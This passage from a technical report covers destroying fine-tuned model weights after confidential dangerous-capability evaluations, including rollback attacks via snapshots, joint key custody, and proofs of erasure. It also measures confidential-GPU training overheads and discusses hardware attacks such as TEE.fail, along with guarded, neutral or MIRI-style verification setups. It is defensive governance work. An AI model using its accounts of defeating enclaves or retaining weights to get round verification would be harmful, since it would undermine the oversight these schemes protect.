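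An adapter doesn't work without the base weights, but those could leak years later, and anyone who had kept the 168 MB adapter file could then combine the two. Hurel and colleagues recall that Meta gave its LLaMA model to approved researchers in February 2023, and that the full weights ended up on BitTorrent, a file-sharing network. The parties can't delete copies that strangers have downloaded, so they have to destroy every copy of the adapter while they still control all of them.

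### Where copies can remain

| Place | What it could hold | How to remove it |
|---|---|---|
| GPU memory | Base weights, adapter, gradients, optimiser state and activations | Overwrite it, then reset the GPU |
| CPU memory | Anything on its way to the GPU or to disk | Stop the enclave, which destroys the memory key |
| Checkpoints | Adapter and optimiser state | Erase the storage key, then delete the files |
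| Swap files and crash dumps | Any part of the CPU's memory, written to disk | Switch both off before the run |
| Caches | Merged weights, questions and half-finished answers | Keep them in memory or on the encrypted disk |
| Logs | Losses, error text and sometimes training text | Treat them like checkpoints |
| Backups | Any file on the disk | Forbid them, or copy only encrypted files |
| Machine snapshots | The whole disk at one moment, sometimes with the memory | Make sure no snapshot contains a usable key |

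Optimiser state is easy to overlook, but it includes a more precise copy of the adapter than the adapter file itself, so deleting only the adapter file would leave the weights intact. A program that saves a checkpoint every ten steps would write 12 GB per run, or 432 GB over the 36 runs in the earlier example, while the finished adapters take up only 6 GB.

The host can make backups and snapshots without entering the enclave. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that insecure backups can compromise a model's confidentiality, and that a cloud company's administration tools can duplicate a service. The parties should therefore assume that someone has copied the disk, and make sure the copy is unreadable.

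### Clearing the memory

The weights in the CPU's memory are the easiest to destroy, because the chip destroys the memory's encryption key when the enclave stops. According to Trask and colleagues, software inside the enclave also encrypts whatever it writes to disk, using keys that exist only in that protected memory. Stopping the enclave therefore makes the data in both places unreadable. The enclave's host can stop it at any time but can't read its contents.

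The H100, the type of GPU in the Gemini pilot, protects its memory differently, by blocking access from outside. Data travel between the CPU and GPU through a shared area of system memory that NVIDIA calls an encrypted bounce buffer. *Hopper Confidential Computing How it Works under the Hood*, a set of NVIDIA slides, shows the GPU decrypting the data as it copies them into its own protected memory. From then on, according to the security company Edgeless Systems, "everything runs in plaintext inside the GPU".

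The H100's memory has no encryption key that could be destroyed to make it unreadable, so the approved program should overwrite the contents before it stops. At roughly 3 TB per second, overwriting 80 GB takes about 30 milliseconds. The program may not be able to reach areas that the GPU's firmware reserves, so the GPU also has to clear its memory on reset before anyone else can use it. The parties should get the manufacturer's written confirmation that it does. A suitable document is a *statement of volatility*, in which a vendor lists the parts of a product that can hold sensitive data. NIST, the US standards institute, describes it in a July 2025 draft of its guidance on erasing data.

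Some newer GPUs do encrypt their memory. According to NVIDIA's release notes, the RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell Server Edition encrypts traffic between the processor and its external memory chips. But in that mode each protected virtual machine gets only one GPU, which doesn't have enough memory for the 140 GB of base weights in the running example. The mode also doesn't yet support replacing keys during operation (key rotation), so the parties should end the whole session instead of relying on it.

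### Erasing the key instead of the data

Overwriting is unreliable on modern storage. A flash drive spreads its writes across spare cells that the user can't address. NIST's draft gives the example of a drive with 1,024 GB of physical capacity, of which the user can reach 900 GB. The other 124 GB could hold more than 700 of the adapters in the running example. In cloud storage, the customer has no direct access to the physical drives.

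*Cryptographic erase* avoids this problem. The program encrypts the data before storing them and later destroys the key, leaving only unreadable ciphertext. Destroying the key typically takes a fraction of a second, however much data there is. NIST's current guidance, *Guidelines for Media Sanitization* (SP 800-88 Revision 2, 2025), treats sanitisation as making access to data infeasible "for a given level of effort". For cryptographic erase, that is the effort of breaking the key or the encryption method, whichever is weaker. The draft says that cryptographic erase may be the only workable way to purge cloud storage.

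The draft attaches conditions to the method, and each has a counterpart in the training enclave:

- **Encryption comes first.** Cryptographic erase is unsuitable if sensitive data reached the drive before encryption began. The approved program should therefore refuse to accept weights or demonstrations until it has set up the encrypted disk.
- **No copy of the key survives.** This includes *wrapped* keys, which are keys encrypted under another key. Destroying the outer key also works, provided that no unwrapped copy exists.
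- **Somebody knows where the keys have been.** Software often leaves keys in files or other ordinary storage. The draft says not to trust cryptographic erase on a backed-up device without strong confidence about how its keys were handled elsewhere.

The final version came out in September 2025. According to NIST's announcement, it differs from the 2014 edition by allowing more types of key, following an international standard for wiping them, and clarifying when keys managed outside the device may be acceptable.

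If the parties used one key for the whole evaluation, they would have to keep or destroy everything together. They could instead give each of the 36 runs its own key, and erase a finished run by destroying its key while others continue. A 2024 presentation by the storage industry association SNIA describes a similar method, in which a drive can use a different key for each write and loses the keys when it loses power. In SNIA's scheme, a separate key-management machine stores the original keys, so the parties would have to erase them there too.

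Cryptographic erase leaves the encrypted files behind, and someone could keep a copy in the hope of breaking the encryption one day. So the parties should also delete those files, even though they can't be sure of reaching every copy.

### How an old snapshot can bring a key back

If the storage key exists only in the enclave's memory, a power cut destroys it along with every checkpoint. That is acceptable for a three-minute training run. But the full set of 36 runs would take about 360 processor-hours, or about 45 hours on eight processors, and the parties would want to be able to resume it after a failure. To allow that, the key has to be stored in some form outside the enclave's memory.

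A common solution is *sealing*. The enclave encrypts the storage key under a second key, which the chip derives from its own secret and the fingerprint of the approved software. The sealed key can sit on an ordinary disk because only the same software on the same chip can open it. This works well for restarts but creates a problem for deletion:

1. During training, the host takes a snapshot of the disk, which contains the encrypted checkpoints and the sealed key.
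2. After testing, the program deletes the sealed key and reports that it has done so.
3. The host restores the snapshot and starts the approved program again.
4. The chip derives the same second key as before, and the program opens the sealed key and the checkpoints.

The attestation looks normal because the software is unchanged. The program can't detect that the evaluation has ended, because the snapshot was taken before any record of the ending existed. Security engineers call restoring an earlier state like this a *rollback*. The host still can't read the weights directly, but it has a working copy of the tuned model and could exploit any flaw later found in the approved program.

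A *monotonic counter*, a hardware counter that can only go up, lets the program detect old data. Suppose the counter is at 7 and the program stores that number with the sealed key. When the program erases the key, it also raises the counter to 8. A restored snapshot still contains 7, which doesn't match the counter, so the program stops. The counter has to be outside the snapshot. Some virtual machines have a simulated security chip whose contents are a file on the host, and restoring the snapshot would return a counter stored there to 7. The method also relies on the program to check the counter, because the old sealed key could still open the checkpoints.

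*Joint key custody* removes that weakness. The owner and the evaluator each choose a random number, called a share, and the enclave combines the two:

K = K(owner) ⊕ K(evaluator)

The operation ⊕ compares the shares bit by bit and gives 1 where they differ. If the owner's share is 0110 and the evaluator's is 1101, the key is 1011. Either share alone reveals nothing about the key, since every possible key remains equally likely. Each party sends its share only after checking a fresh attestation, and the enclave never writes the shares or the complete key to disk. Both parties send their shares again after a crash, but they refuse to once the evaluation is over, so a snapshot restored after that contains encrypted checkpoints without the key to decrypt them.

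Either party can make the checkpoints unreadable by destroying every copy of its own key share, whatever the other does, so neither has to trust the other to confirm the deletion. Both still have to trust that the complete key never left the enclave and that nobody stored a readable copy of the weights elsewhere.

### Can a machine prove that it has erased its memory?

Researchers have worked on this problem for small devices such as wireless sensors, mostly as a way to remove malicious software. In *Secure Code Update for Embedded Devices via Proofs of Secure Erasure* (2010), Perito and Tsudik proposed that a verifier fill the device's entire memory with random data, which the device then sends back. Random data can't be compressed, so a device that returns every bit has had no room to keep any of its old data.

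Sending all the random data back is slow, so Perito and Tsudik's improved version has the device reply with a short checksum. Calculating the checksum requires a key, which is the last part of the random data. The device can't start the calculation until the key arrives, so it has to store everything that came before. With an ordinary hash, the device could update the hash as the data arrived and throw the data away.

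On a sensor with 644 KB of memory, receiving the data took about 59 seconds and the fastest checksum took another 28. The same method would be practical on a server. Over a 10-gigabit-per-second connection, filling 640 GB of memory on eight GPUs would take about eight and a half minutes, and filling 30 TB of drives would take under seven hours.

The assumptions are much harder to satisfy than the timing. Perito and Tsudik assume that the verifier knows the size of the memory, that nobody has changed the hardware, and that the device contacts no one else during the test. A server has spare flash cells, memory in its network cards and fast links to its neighbours. In *Software-Based Memory Erasure with relaxed isolation requirements* (2024), Bursuc, Mauw and colleagues point out that a device can trivially defeat these protocols if another machine can compute the proof for it.

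Their own protocols tolerate an outside helper as long as the link to it is fairly slow. The verifier sends a series of quick questions and times the answers, so a device that had to contact the helper would reply too late. But a helper in the next rack of a data centre is only microseconds away, which leaves very little delay to detect.

Gil-Pons, Mauw and Trujillo-Rasua (2025), in *Empirical Evaluation of Memory-Erasure Protocols*, ran seven protocols on three microcontrollers, the largest with 440 KB of memory. No protocol was best in every setting. Some avoid sending large amounts of random data by having the device generate the data that fills its memory from a short seed. The earliest of these takes time proportional to the square of the memory size, and a faster successor can prove erasure of only 1/32 of the memory. With one of the protocols by Bursuc and colleagues, 71 timed questions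 prove that a device has erased 90% of an 8 KB memory, with a one-in-a-thousand chance that a cheating device passes.

Proof that a device has erased most of its memory isn't enough here, though it may be enough to remove a large piece of malicious software. Even a proof covering 99.9% of 640 GB would leave 640 MB, enough for three adapters. A storage key takes only 32 bytes, so it could fit in the working memory used to calculate the checksum, which the random data can't fill. In Perito and Tsudik's experiments, that calculation alone needed more than 100 bytes. They suggest including this memory in the checksum as well.

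*Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Monfared, Ganji and colleagues, 2026) describes the nearest equivalent for GPUs. A challenger fills a large part of the GPU's memory with random data and, at unpredictable times, asks for a hash that requires reading the data in a random order. If the GPU has moved the data elsewhere to make room, it has to fetch them over a slower connection, which delays the answer. Moving 70 GB over a link that carries 64 GB per second would add about 1.1 seconds. Monfared and colleagues present the test as a sign of how a GPU is being used, not as proof, but it could still be a useful extra check that the random data have displaced the weights.

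All these methods are also designed to meet a weaker standard than permanent destruction. Gil-Pons and colleagues note that permanent erasure has to withstand forensic tools and physical access to the device, while malware removal doesn't.

### Why no protocol can rule out an earlier copy

The evaluator cannot tell from the record of an erasure test whether the training program sent the adapter to a second machine just before the test began. In either case, the first machine receives the same random data, fills its memory with it and returns the same correct checksum, so the records are identical.

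*Secure Memory Erasure in the Presence of Man-in-the-Middle Attackers* (2019) formally defines a protocol as achieving secure erasure if every successful run includes a moment when the device's entire writable memory matches the verifier's data. This definition doesn't cover data that left the device before that moment.

Evidence of deletion is therefore only as reliable as the confinement of the weights beforehand. Sealed training can confine them strongly. If the release rule really limits everything that leaves the enclave to 1,000 bits, a 1.3-billion-bit adapter can't have left that way. But a 256-bit storage key could have, and it would decrypt any earlier backup of the adapter, which is a good reason to delete the encrypted files as well as the key.

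The evaluator can confirm much less when the owner runs the training. The owner controls the machines and the backups, so even a perfect erasure test on one server wouldn't reveal a copy on another. The evaluator must rely on contracts and records instead. Hurel and colleagues recommend checklists for ending the evaluation and contract clauses that require data destruction. These make mistakes less likely and a breach easier to punish, but they don't prove that the weights are gone.

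### Someone who kept the data can train the model again

One training pass over the evaluator's 2,000 demonstrations takes eight processors about three minutes, which costs about a dollar at $2.50 per processor-hour. An owner that destroys the tuned weights but keeps the demonstrations can therefore retrain them for almost nothing. When the owner runs the training, deleting the demonstrations matters more than deleting the tuned weights. Even then, staff who remember even one good demonstration may be able to restore the ability.

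Sealed training makes the tuned model harder to recreate after deletion. The owner keeps the base weights and the evaluator keeps the demonstrations, so neither can recreate the model alone. The owner can still train a dangerous version on its own data, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. No deletion procedure can prevent that, but training this way wouldn't expose the evaluator's material.

The tuned model's 500 answers need the same treatment as the weights, because they too could serve as a training set.

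### Keeping enough to settle a dispute

If the parties destroy everything immediately, nobody can re-examine a surprising result. An owner might say the grader made mistakes, or an evaluator might suspect the program loaded the wrong adapter. Some evaluators may also have a legal duty to keep records. NIST's draft advises US agencies to consult their records officers before erasing anything, because the Federal Records Act restricts the destruction of federal records.

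| What the parties keep | What someone can check later | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Hashes only | Whether a file that turns up later is the original | Nobody can test the model again |
| The 500 answers, sealed under two keys | Whether the grading was right | The answers may be hazardous |
| The adapter, sealed under two keys | How the same model answers old or new questions | A dangerous model exists until the term ends |
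| A recipe for repeating the training | Whether the same training gives a similar score | The new weights may differ slightly |

Hashes are easy to compute and fairly safe if the program mixes in a secret random number, but they settle few disputes. A hash can confirm that a surviving adapter is the one the enclave tested, but it can't show how a deleted adapter would have answered.

For sealed retention, the enclave encrypts the material under a key made from two new shares, one from each party. Decrypting the material requires both shares and an enclave running a program that both parties have approved. The parties don't need a trusted clock to enforce the time limit, because either party can end the retention by destroying its share on the agreed date.

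Either party can also destroy its share too early. An owner with an embarrassing score might do so when the evaluator asks for a second look. The contract should therefore specify the consequences of a refusal, for example that the original score stands if the owner refuses and that the evaluator must withdraw it if the evaluator refuses. If an arbitrator held a third share and any two shares could open the material, neither party could block a review alone, but the arbitrator and one party could open the weights without the other's consent.

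The third remedy is to keep only the recipe for making the weights. The recipe consists of the approved program, the settings, the random seed, the type of hardware, and hashes of the base weights and demonstrations. Each party keeps its own inputs, which it would probably do anyway. The dangerous model then doesn't exist between the evaluation and the dispute, and both parties must cooperate to recreate it. The recipe is useless if the owner deletes that version of its base weights, so the contract should require the owner to keep them for the agreed term.

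The recreated adapter's hash may not match the old one because of rounding. The parties should compare scores instead, and agree beforehand on how large a difference is acceptable. They can estimate that difference by training one adapter twice with identical settings during the original evaluation. Reinforcement learning is harder to repeat because a small numerical difference can change one sampled answer, which changes the next update and every answer after it.

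For the supervised runs in the running example, keeping the recipe and the sealed answers seems best. The answers to all 500 questions take up about 2 MB per run, or 72 MB for 36 runs, and are enough to settle a complaint about grading. The recipe covers most other complaints at little cost. Keeping sealed weights makes more sense after a long run of reinforcement learning, which would be expensive to repeat and might give a different result.

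### A shutdown sequence for the running example

The sequence below is a proposal for sealed training. The Gemini pilot's procedure also ended with the parties shutting down the enclave, but the pilot had no tuned weights to destroy. Before training, the approved software must switch off swap files and crash dumps, encrypt the disk before any secrets arrive, and build the storage key from the two parties' shares. The parties must also agree to keep the answers for 30 days.

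| Step | Who acts | Evidence that it happened |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Check the hash chain for all 36 runs, release the agreed scores and accept no more questions | Approved program | Both parties receive the scores and the results of the checks |
| 2. Encrypt the answers under a new key made from two new shares, and save the recipe | Approved program | Each party confirms that it still has its share and its own inputs |
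| 3. Delete adapters, merged copies, optimiser state, checkpoints, caches and logs | Approved program | The signed statement in step 6 |
| 4. Overwrite GPU memory | Approved program | The signed statement, and perhaps a timed memory test |
| 5. Erase the storage key and both shares of it from the enclave's memory | Approved program | The signed statement |
| 6. Sign a statement, in wording fixed beforehand, that steps 3 to 5 are complete | Approved program | Both parties check the signature against the attestation |
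| 7. Stop the enclave, reset the GPUs, and delete the disks and any snapshots | Host and cloud company | The cloud company's records, and the manufacturer's description of what a reset clears |
| 8. Destroy every copy of the storage-key shares and cancel all login details | Each party separately | Each party knows what it did with its own share |
| 9. After 30 days, destroy the shares for the answers and delete the encrypted file | Each party separately | As in step 8 |

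The enclave has to sign the statement before it stops, because a stopped program can't sign anything. The statement therefore can't cover the destruction of the memory key or the GPU reset, and the parties rely on the hardware makers and the cloud company for those. Each party can trust the evidence from step 8 most, because that evidence depends on the party's own actions.

If the enclave crashes between steps 3 and 6, there will be no signed statement. The parties shouldn't restart it just to get one, since that would mean sending their shares again and making the checkpoints readable. They should go straight to steps 7 and 8 and record that the statement is missing. If the crash came before step 2 was complete, the answers are lost too, and the parties would have to rely on their own copies of the recipe in any later dispute.

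## Can today's secure hardware carry the training?

Sealed training needs an enclave that can hold the owner's model, train it at a tolerable speed and keep its secrets from whoever controls the machine. Current hardware is large and fast enough for a model like the running example. Its protection is much weaker against a determined attacker who controls the machine, and weakest against one who can open the case.

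### Where the time goes

A GPU's confidential mode hardly slows its arithmetic. It mainly slows communication, because the hardware has to protect data and commands that travel between chips. Asad and Grunseid, who work for the company Confidential.ai, reached this conclusion by running the same jobs with the protections on and off. Verma and Drean (2026) reached it the same way in *How does NVIDIA Confidential Computing impact inference and training performance?*, written for the enclave company Tinfoil.

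A GPU depends on the CPU to start each small operation, called a kernel. On one B200, a GPU from NVIDIA's Blackwell generation, Asad and Grunseid found that starting a kernel took 3.45 microseconds normally and 15.7 in confidential mode. They then imitated a small model generating text, with about 181 kernels per step, and confidential mode made this 2.41 times slower. When they recorded the whole sequence once, as what is called a CUDA graph, and replayed it with a single command, the slowdown fell to 4%.

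This explains the slowdown in Pour Demain's test of GLM-5.1 on eight H200 GPUs. McCann-Sayles and Verma put the usual overhead for inference at 5% to 7%, and measured 6.7% for GLM-5.1. With inspection hooks attached, they report 33% to 38%. Their table gives 33.4% for GLM-5.1, and the 38% seems to come from another test. The hooks are Python code that copies out activations as each layer runs. Replaying a recording would skip the hooks, so the inspection tool turns the recordings off. Turning them off without attaching any hooks produced an overhead of 33.1%, so the hooks themselves add little.

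These percentages understate how much inspection slows a job, because jobs run slowly without the recordings even on an unprotected machine. In the same table, one job took 0.49 seconds in confidential mode with recordings and 2.17 seconds with the hooks, more than four times as long. Reference-grafting, which reads and sets activations, would probably be slowed in the same way unless the approved program recorded its edits as part of the sequence.

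### Why training is affected differently

When a model generates text, each step adds one token per conversation, so the GPUs exchange tiny messages. The fixed overhead of sending each message accounts for most of the communication time. A training step processes whole demonstrations at once, so the messages are much larger.

Suppose eight GPUs share every layer of the running example. They add up their partial results about twice per layer in the forward pass and twice in the backward pass, or 320 times per step. Each sum covers 20,000 tokens with 8,192 two-byte numbers per token, which is 328 MB, so a step combines about 105 GB of intermediate results. The adapter's gradient is only 168 MB, but training an adapter instead of the full weights avoids little of this traffic.

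Both studies found that confidential mode on Blackwell cuts the speed of large transfers between GPUs by about 11%. It slows small messages more. Asad and Grunseid measured 14.5 microseconds for a short message, compared with 3.7 without confidential mode.

Older estimates were far worse. Lee, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Characterization of GPU TEE Overheads in Distributed Data Parallel ML Training*, studied training in which each GPU holds a full copy of the model and the GPUs combine their gradients by passing pieces around a ring. With n GPUs and k such exchanges per step, each GPU performs

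4 × k × (n − 1)

encryption and decryption operations, counting both directions. GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, needed 142 exchanges, or 1,704 operations on four GPUs. It ran 41.6 times slower, and the average across six models was 8.68 times. NVIDIA had not released drivers for this arrangement, so Lee and colleagues imitated the encryption with their own GPU programs. Sending the gradients in fewer, larger bundles reduced the slowdown for GPT-2 XL to about three times. Real hardware has since done much better, but large bundles are still good practice.

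### Measured overheads for fine-tuning

Verma and Drean report lost throughput, and Asad and Grunseid report extra time, so the table lists every result as extra time. Each job used eight GPUs.

| Training job | GPU | Extra time | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B, adapter | B300 (Blackwell) | 42% | Verma and Drean |
| Llama 3.3 70B, full | B300 (Blackwell) | 27% | Verma and Drean |
| Gemma 4 31B, adapter | H200 (Hopper) | 48% | Verma and Drean |
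| Gemma 4 31B, full | H200 (Hopper) | 22% | Verma and Drean |
| In-house 41B model, 16-bit | B200 (Blackwell) | 13% | Asad and Grunseid |
| In-house 41B model, 8-bit | B200 (Blackwell) | 24% | Asad and Grunseid |
| In-house mixture of experts, 43B | B200 (Blackwell) | 11% | Asad and Grunseid |

Adapter training loses a larger share of its speed because each step needs less arithmetic but almost as much coordination. 8-bit training is affected in the same way because it speeds up the arithmetic but not the exchanges between GPUs.

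The two studies disagree about what causes the training overhead. Asad and Grunseid attribute all of it to encrypted traffic between GPUs. Verma and Drean note that the older H200 doesn't encrypt that traffic but adds nearly the same delay to each small exchange, 9 to 13 microseconds against 10 to 15 on Blackwell. They suspect the delay comes from the firmware that sets up each exchange. The gap between 13% and 27% overhead for full training has no settled explanation, because the studies also used different software and models, and Verma and Drean ran each training job only once per mode.

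The Llama 3.3 70B figures are the best guide to the running example, since the two models have the same shape. Protection would lengthen one pass of adapter training over the evaluator's 2,000 demonstrations from about three minutes to just over four. Full fine-tuning needs roughly six operations per parameter for each token instead of four, so the same pass would take about 4.4 minutes without protection and 5.5 with it. The set of 36 adapter runs would grow from 360 processor-hours to about 510, or 64 hours on eight GPUs. At $2.50 per processor-hour, the protection would cost less than $400, which is too little to be a reason to avoid sealed training.

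### Does the job fit?

Full fine-tuning of the running example needs about 1.1 TB of memory, not counting activations. Eight B200s have 183 GB each, or 1.46 TB in total, and confidential mode reserves only 0.7 GB per GPU. Eight H200s have about 1.13 TB in total, which leaves almost no room for activations, so the program would have to keep some data in CPU memory and fetch it over the slow encrypted link.

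Adapter training needs about 141 GB plus activations, so it could fit on a single B200 if the program processed a few demonstrations at a time. Eight of the 36 runs could then proceed in parallel with no traffic between GPUs. Each run would take longer, but the whole set might finish sooner, though neither study timed this layout.

Loading a model is slower than usual because the CPU encrypts everything it sends to the GPU. Asad and Grunseid measured about 10 GB per second per GPU and found that extra CPU threads didn't help. *Performance of Confidential Computing GPUs* (Martínez Ibarra, Stephen and colleagues, 2025) found that a single H100 that kept swapping models had 45% to 70% higher throughput with the protections off, mainly because models loaded faster. Phala, another confidential-computing company, reports 287 seconds to load GPT-OSS-120B with the default software.

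Adapter runs can avoid most of this delay because the base weights are frozen and can stay in GPU memory while the program replaces the adapter. Full fine-tuning overwrites the base weights, so each new run has to reload them. At Phala's loading time, 36 fresh starts would take nearly three hours.

For full fine-tuning, the program should use the GPUs to compute the hash chain proposed earlier. Each step produces 980 GB of weights and optimiser state to hash. Moving that to the CPU at 10 GB per second from each of eight GPUs would take 12 seconds, while the training step takes about 3.3 seconds. An adapter produces 1.2 GB per step, which is small enough to hash on either the CPU or the GPUs.

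### Links between GPUs, and between servers

The H100 and H200 belong to NVIDIA's Hopper generation. In confidential mode, Hopper isolates a group of GPUs from the rest of the machine but leaves the traffic between them unencrypted, so Pour Demain's test of GLM-5.1 relied on nobody tapping those links. Blackwell encrypts that traffic and also treats the switch that joins the GPUs as untrusted. The switch can therefore no longer add up partial results for them. Verma and Drean consider this good for security and one reason Blackwell loses more speed than Hopper.

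Both generations have trouble when training spans more than one server. Network cards normally read GPU memory directly, but Asad and Grunseid report that confidential mode blocks this on their Blackwell system. Data must instead go from the GPU to its server's CPU, then to the other server's CPU and GPU, with encryption along the way. Asad and Grunseid did not measure the overhead, which could be large.

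The limit matters for the biggest models. At 16 bytes per parameter, full fine-tuning of a 744-billion-parameter model such as GLM-5.1 needs 11.9 TB of GPU memory, which takes at least 66 B200s in nine servers. Training an adapter could still fit in one server if each frozen weight took one byte.

NVIDIA's next generation, Vera Rubin, is meant to remove this limit. VentureBeat describes the Vera Rubin NVL72, announced in January 2026, as the first system to extend confidential computing across a whole rack. According to NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions*, it joins 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs in one protected domain. NVIDIA says the platform's chips are in full production. It also claims that confidential computing can keep up to 98% of normal performance, but it does not say whether this applies to training, and Blackwell's training results were well below that.

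### Attacks on the hardware

An enclave's memory chips sit outside the processor, so an attacker with access to the machine can interfere with the connection between them. The processor encrypts what it stores there, but in current servers the same data at the same address always produce the same encrypted value. In *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, Gloria Z (2026) considers it fairly easy to extract keys this way when states check on each other.

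In October 2025, academic researchers demonstrated such an attack, called TEE.fail. They placed a device costing less than $1,000 between a server's processor and its memory, and recovered attestation keys from Intel systems. On AMD systems they recovered other secrets, such as signing keys used by software inside a protected virtual machine. The stolen Intel keys also let them make an unprotected AI job appear protected without breaking NVIDIA's GPU directly, because a confidential GPU depends on an accurate report from the CPU beside it. An earlier attack, BadRAM, altered a memory module so that it misreported its size, which let the host tamper with AMD's enclaves. AMD released firmware to block it.

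Firmware helps less against a device on the memory connection. The *Technical Position Paper on Confidential Computing* (October 2025) from ANSSI, the French cybersecurity agency, points out that manufacturers exclude physical attacks from what they promise to prevent. It states that confidential computing cannot protect data against a hostile administrator who mounts targeted, active attacks. It adds that the technology lacks security certification and that researchers have regularly circumvented it over ten years.

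Some of ANSSI's objections apply even if nobody opens the machine. A hostile host can interrupt an enclave at chosen moments, or run it one instruction at a time and infer secrets from its behaviour. Cloud customers also can't check all the software in a confidential virtual machine, because the provider supplies the first code that runs and often withholds it from review.

ANSSI still recommends turning on confidential computing because it makes many attacks harder. It advises anyone who distrusts the cloud provider to choose a trusted one or use dedicated hardware in a physically controlled place. The paper deals mainly with CPUs, but GPU enclaves depend on them.

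### Why it matters who has the machine

If the parties rent a server from a large cloud company, an outside attacker has to get past the company's guards and find the right machine. If one party hosts the server, that party's engineers can open it whenever they like and practise on an identical one first. The owner, as host, could read the evaluator's demonstrations and questions and forge the record of the training, while an evaluator hosting the server could take the base weights.

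A company caught doing this would face lawsuits and lose customers. A rival state has less to fear and may also have influence over the chip maker. Gloria Z notes that anyone who can use a manufacturer's signing keys can produce a valid attestation for any software without having the chip. Intel, AMD and NVIDIA are American, so a Chinese evaluator would have reason to doubt attestations from a machine in the United States, even if no one had tampered with it.

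Training gives an attacker more time and more chances to observe than testing does. The 36 runs keep secrets in the machine for about 64 hours, while a single test of 500 questions can finish in minutes. Training also repeats data, and some of the elicitation experiments went over one demonstration about a thousand times. Averaging a thousand similar measurements reduces random noise by a factor of about 32, which could make a faint signal in the timing or power use readable. NVIDIA disables precise GPU timers in confidential mode to prevent some such leaks, but the host can still measure the machine from outside. Shortening the run gives no protection against a forged attestation, which succeeds before the first training step.

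### A jointly guarded facility

Two parties that distrust each other could put the server in a room that both guard. This arrangement follows ANSSI's advice about dedicated hardware and can support new training as well as replays of old work. The running example needs only one server with eight GPUs, so the room could be small.

Guards and inspections would make it hard to attach a device to the memory. They can't show that a chip has no hidden flaw, but they can limit what a flawed chip can send out. Naci Cankaya of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on AI risk, describes suitable parts in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*. Glass splitters give both parties a copy of everything that leaves, and one-way optical links carry instructions in. These parts contain no computing logic, so each side can inspect them under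 a microscope.

Radio signals and power lines could still leak secrets. Cankaya thinks that keeping such leaks below kilobits per second is much more achievable than stopping them completely. In the running example, even one kilobit per second would be too much, because over 64 hours it would leak 230 million bits, almost seven times the size of the evaluator's training text. A single four-minute run could leak about 15 demonstrations. The base weights would be much safer, since copying them at that rate would take about 35 years. Cankaya wants stricter shielding for any room where one side's equipment works on the other side's weights and data, and expects the room's small size to make that practical.

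Scher and Thiergart call a mutually trusted data centre for re-running a country's declared work "a tall order". They are more hopeful about physical access in general, which can often replace technical safeguards that don't exist yet.

### A neutral host

The parties could instead rent the server from a company or country that both trust more than they trust each other. The host would run ordinary confidential hardware, so this arrangement could support new training immediately. To steal anything, one party would have to both corrupt the host and defeat the enclave.

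A neutral host suits a company and an outside evaluator well. In the Gemini pilot, Google owned the model and its services also verified the attestation. A neutral host could remove that overlap, but the owner would have to let its encrypted weights leave its premises, which some owners will refuse. Cankaya prefers to keep the audit equipment inside the owner's facility for this reason.

Rival states would find it harder to agree on a host. Both would need to be confident that the host could withstand the other's intelligence services. The chips would probably still come from American manufacturers, and neutral ownership would not fix any flaw already in them.

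### The MIRI design

Cankaya's design avoids chips that both sides must trust. It is a working draft for checking an AI agreement between states, and it operates in two stages:

1. While the owner's machines work, devices on their network cables hash all the traffic. The other side receives only the hashes, and the owner keeps the data.
2. Later, the other side picks hashes at random. The owner has to feed the matching data into an isolated room on its own premises, where at least three separate computer systems repeat the work. The owner trusts one, the other side trusts another, and a third party supplies the third. A result leaves only if they agree.

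Each side can use fast GPUs that it doesn't trust. A small, simple device gives the GPU the inputs but not the owner's claimed result, so a compromised GPU can't copy it. The device then compares the GPU's result with the claimed one.

The systems have to produce identical results, so the owner must record details such as the type of hardware, the software and the batch size. A mismatch could be a fault or a deliberate signal, and each mismatch can leak one bit of information, so the parties must limit how many they accept. Several parts of the design have also not been built.

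The replayed work can include training steps, so the design could help an evaluator check training done by the owner without trusting a chip maker. But it cannot keep the demonstrations secret from the owner, which has already run the training on its own machines and could read them there.

| Arrangement | New training? | Replay of past training? | What the parties still have to trust |
|---|---|---|---|
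| Jointly guarded facility | Yes | Yes | The chips, the shielding and the guards |
| Neutral host | Yes | Yes | The host and the chips |
| Cankaya's design | Not as proposed | Yes, for sampled steps | Their own hardware, the shielding and the inspections |

The replay room could in principle do new training if all three systems carried out every step and compared results before continuing. The computing would cost only a few dollars for a single adapter run. But each side's equipment would process the other's secrets unencrypted, and only the room would keep them from leaking. Three different kinds of hardware would also have to produce results that match to the last bit at every step, because any rounding difference would carry over into the next one. Cankaya cites a demonstration of exact replay, but it covered inference on a model with 4 billion parameters, which is much less demanding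 than training one with 70 billion.
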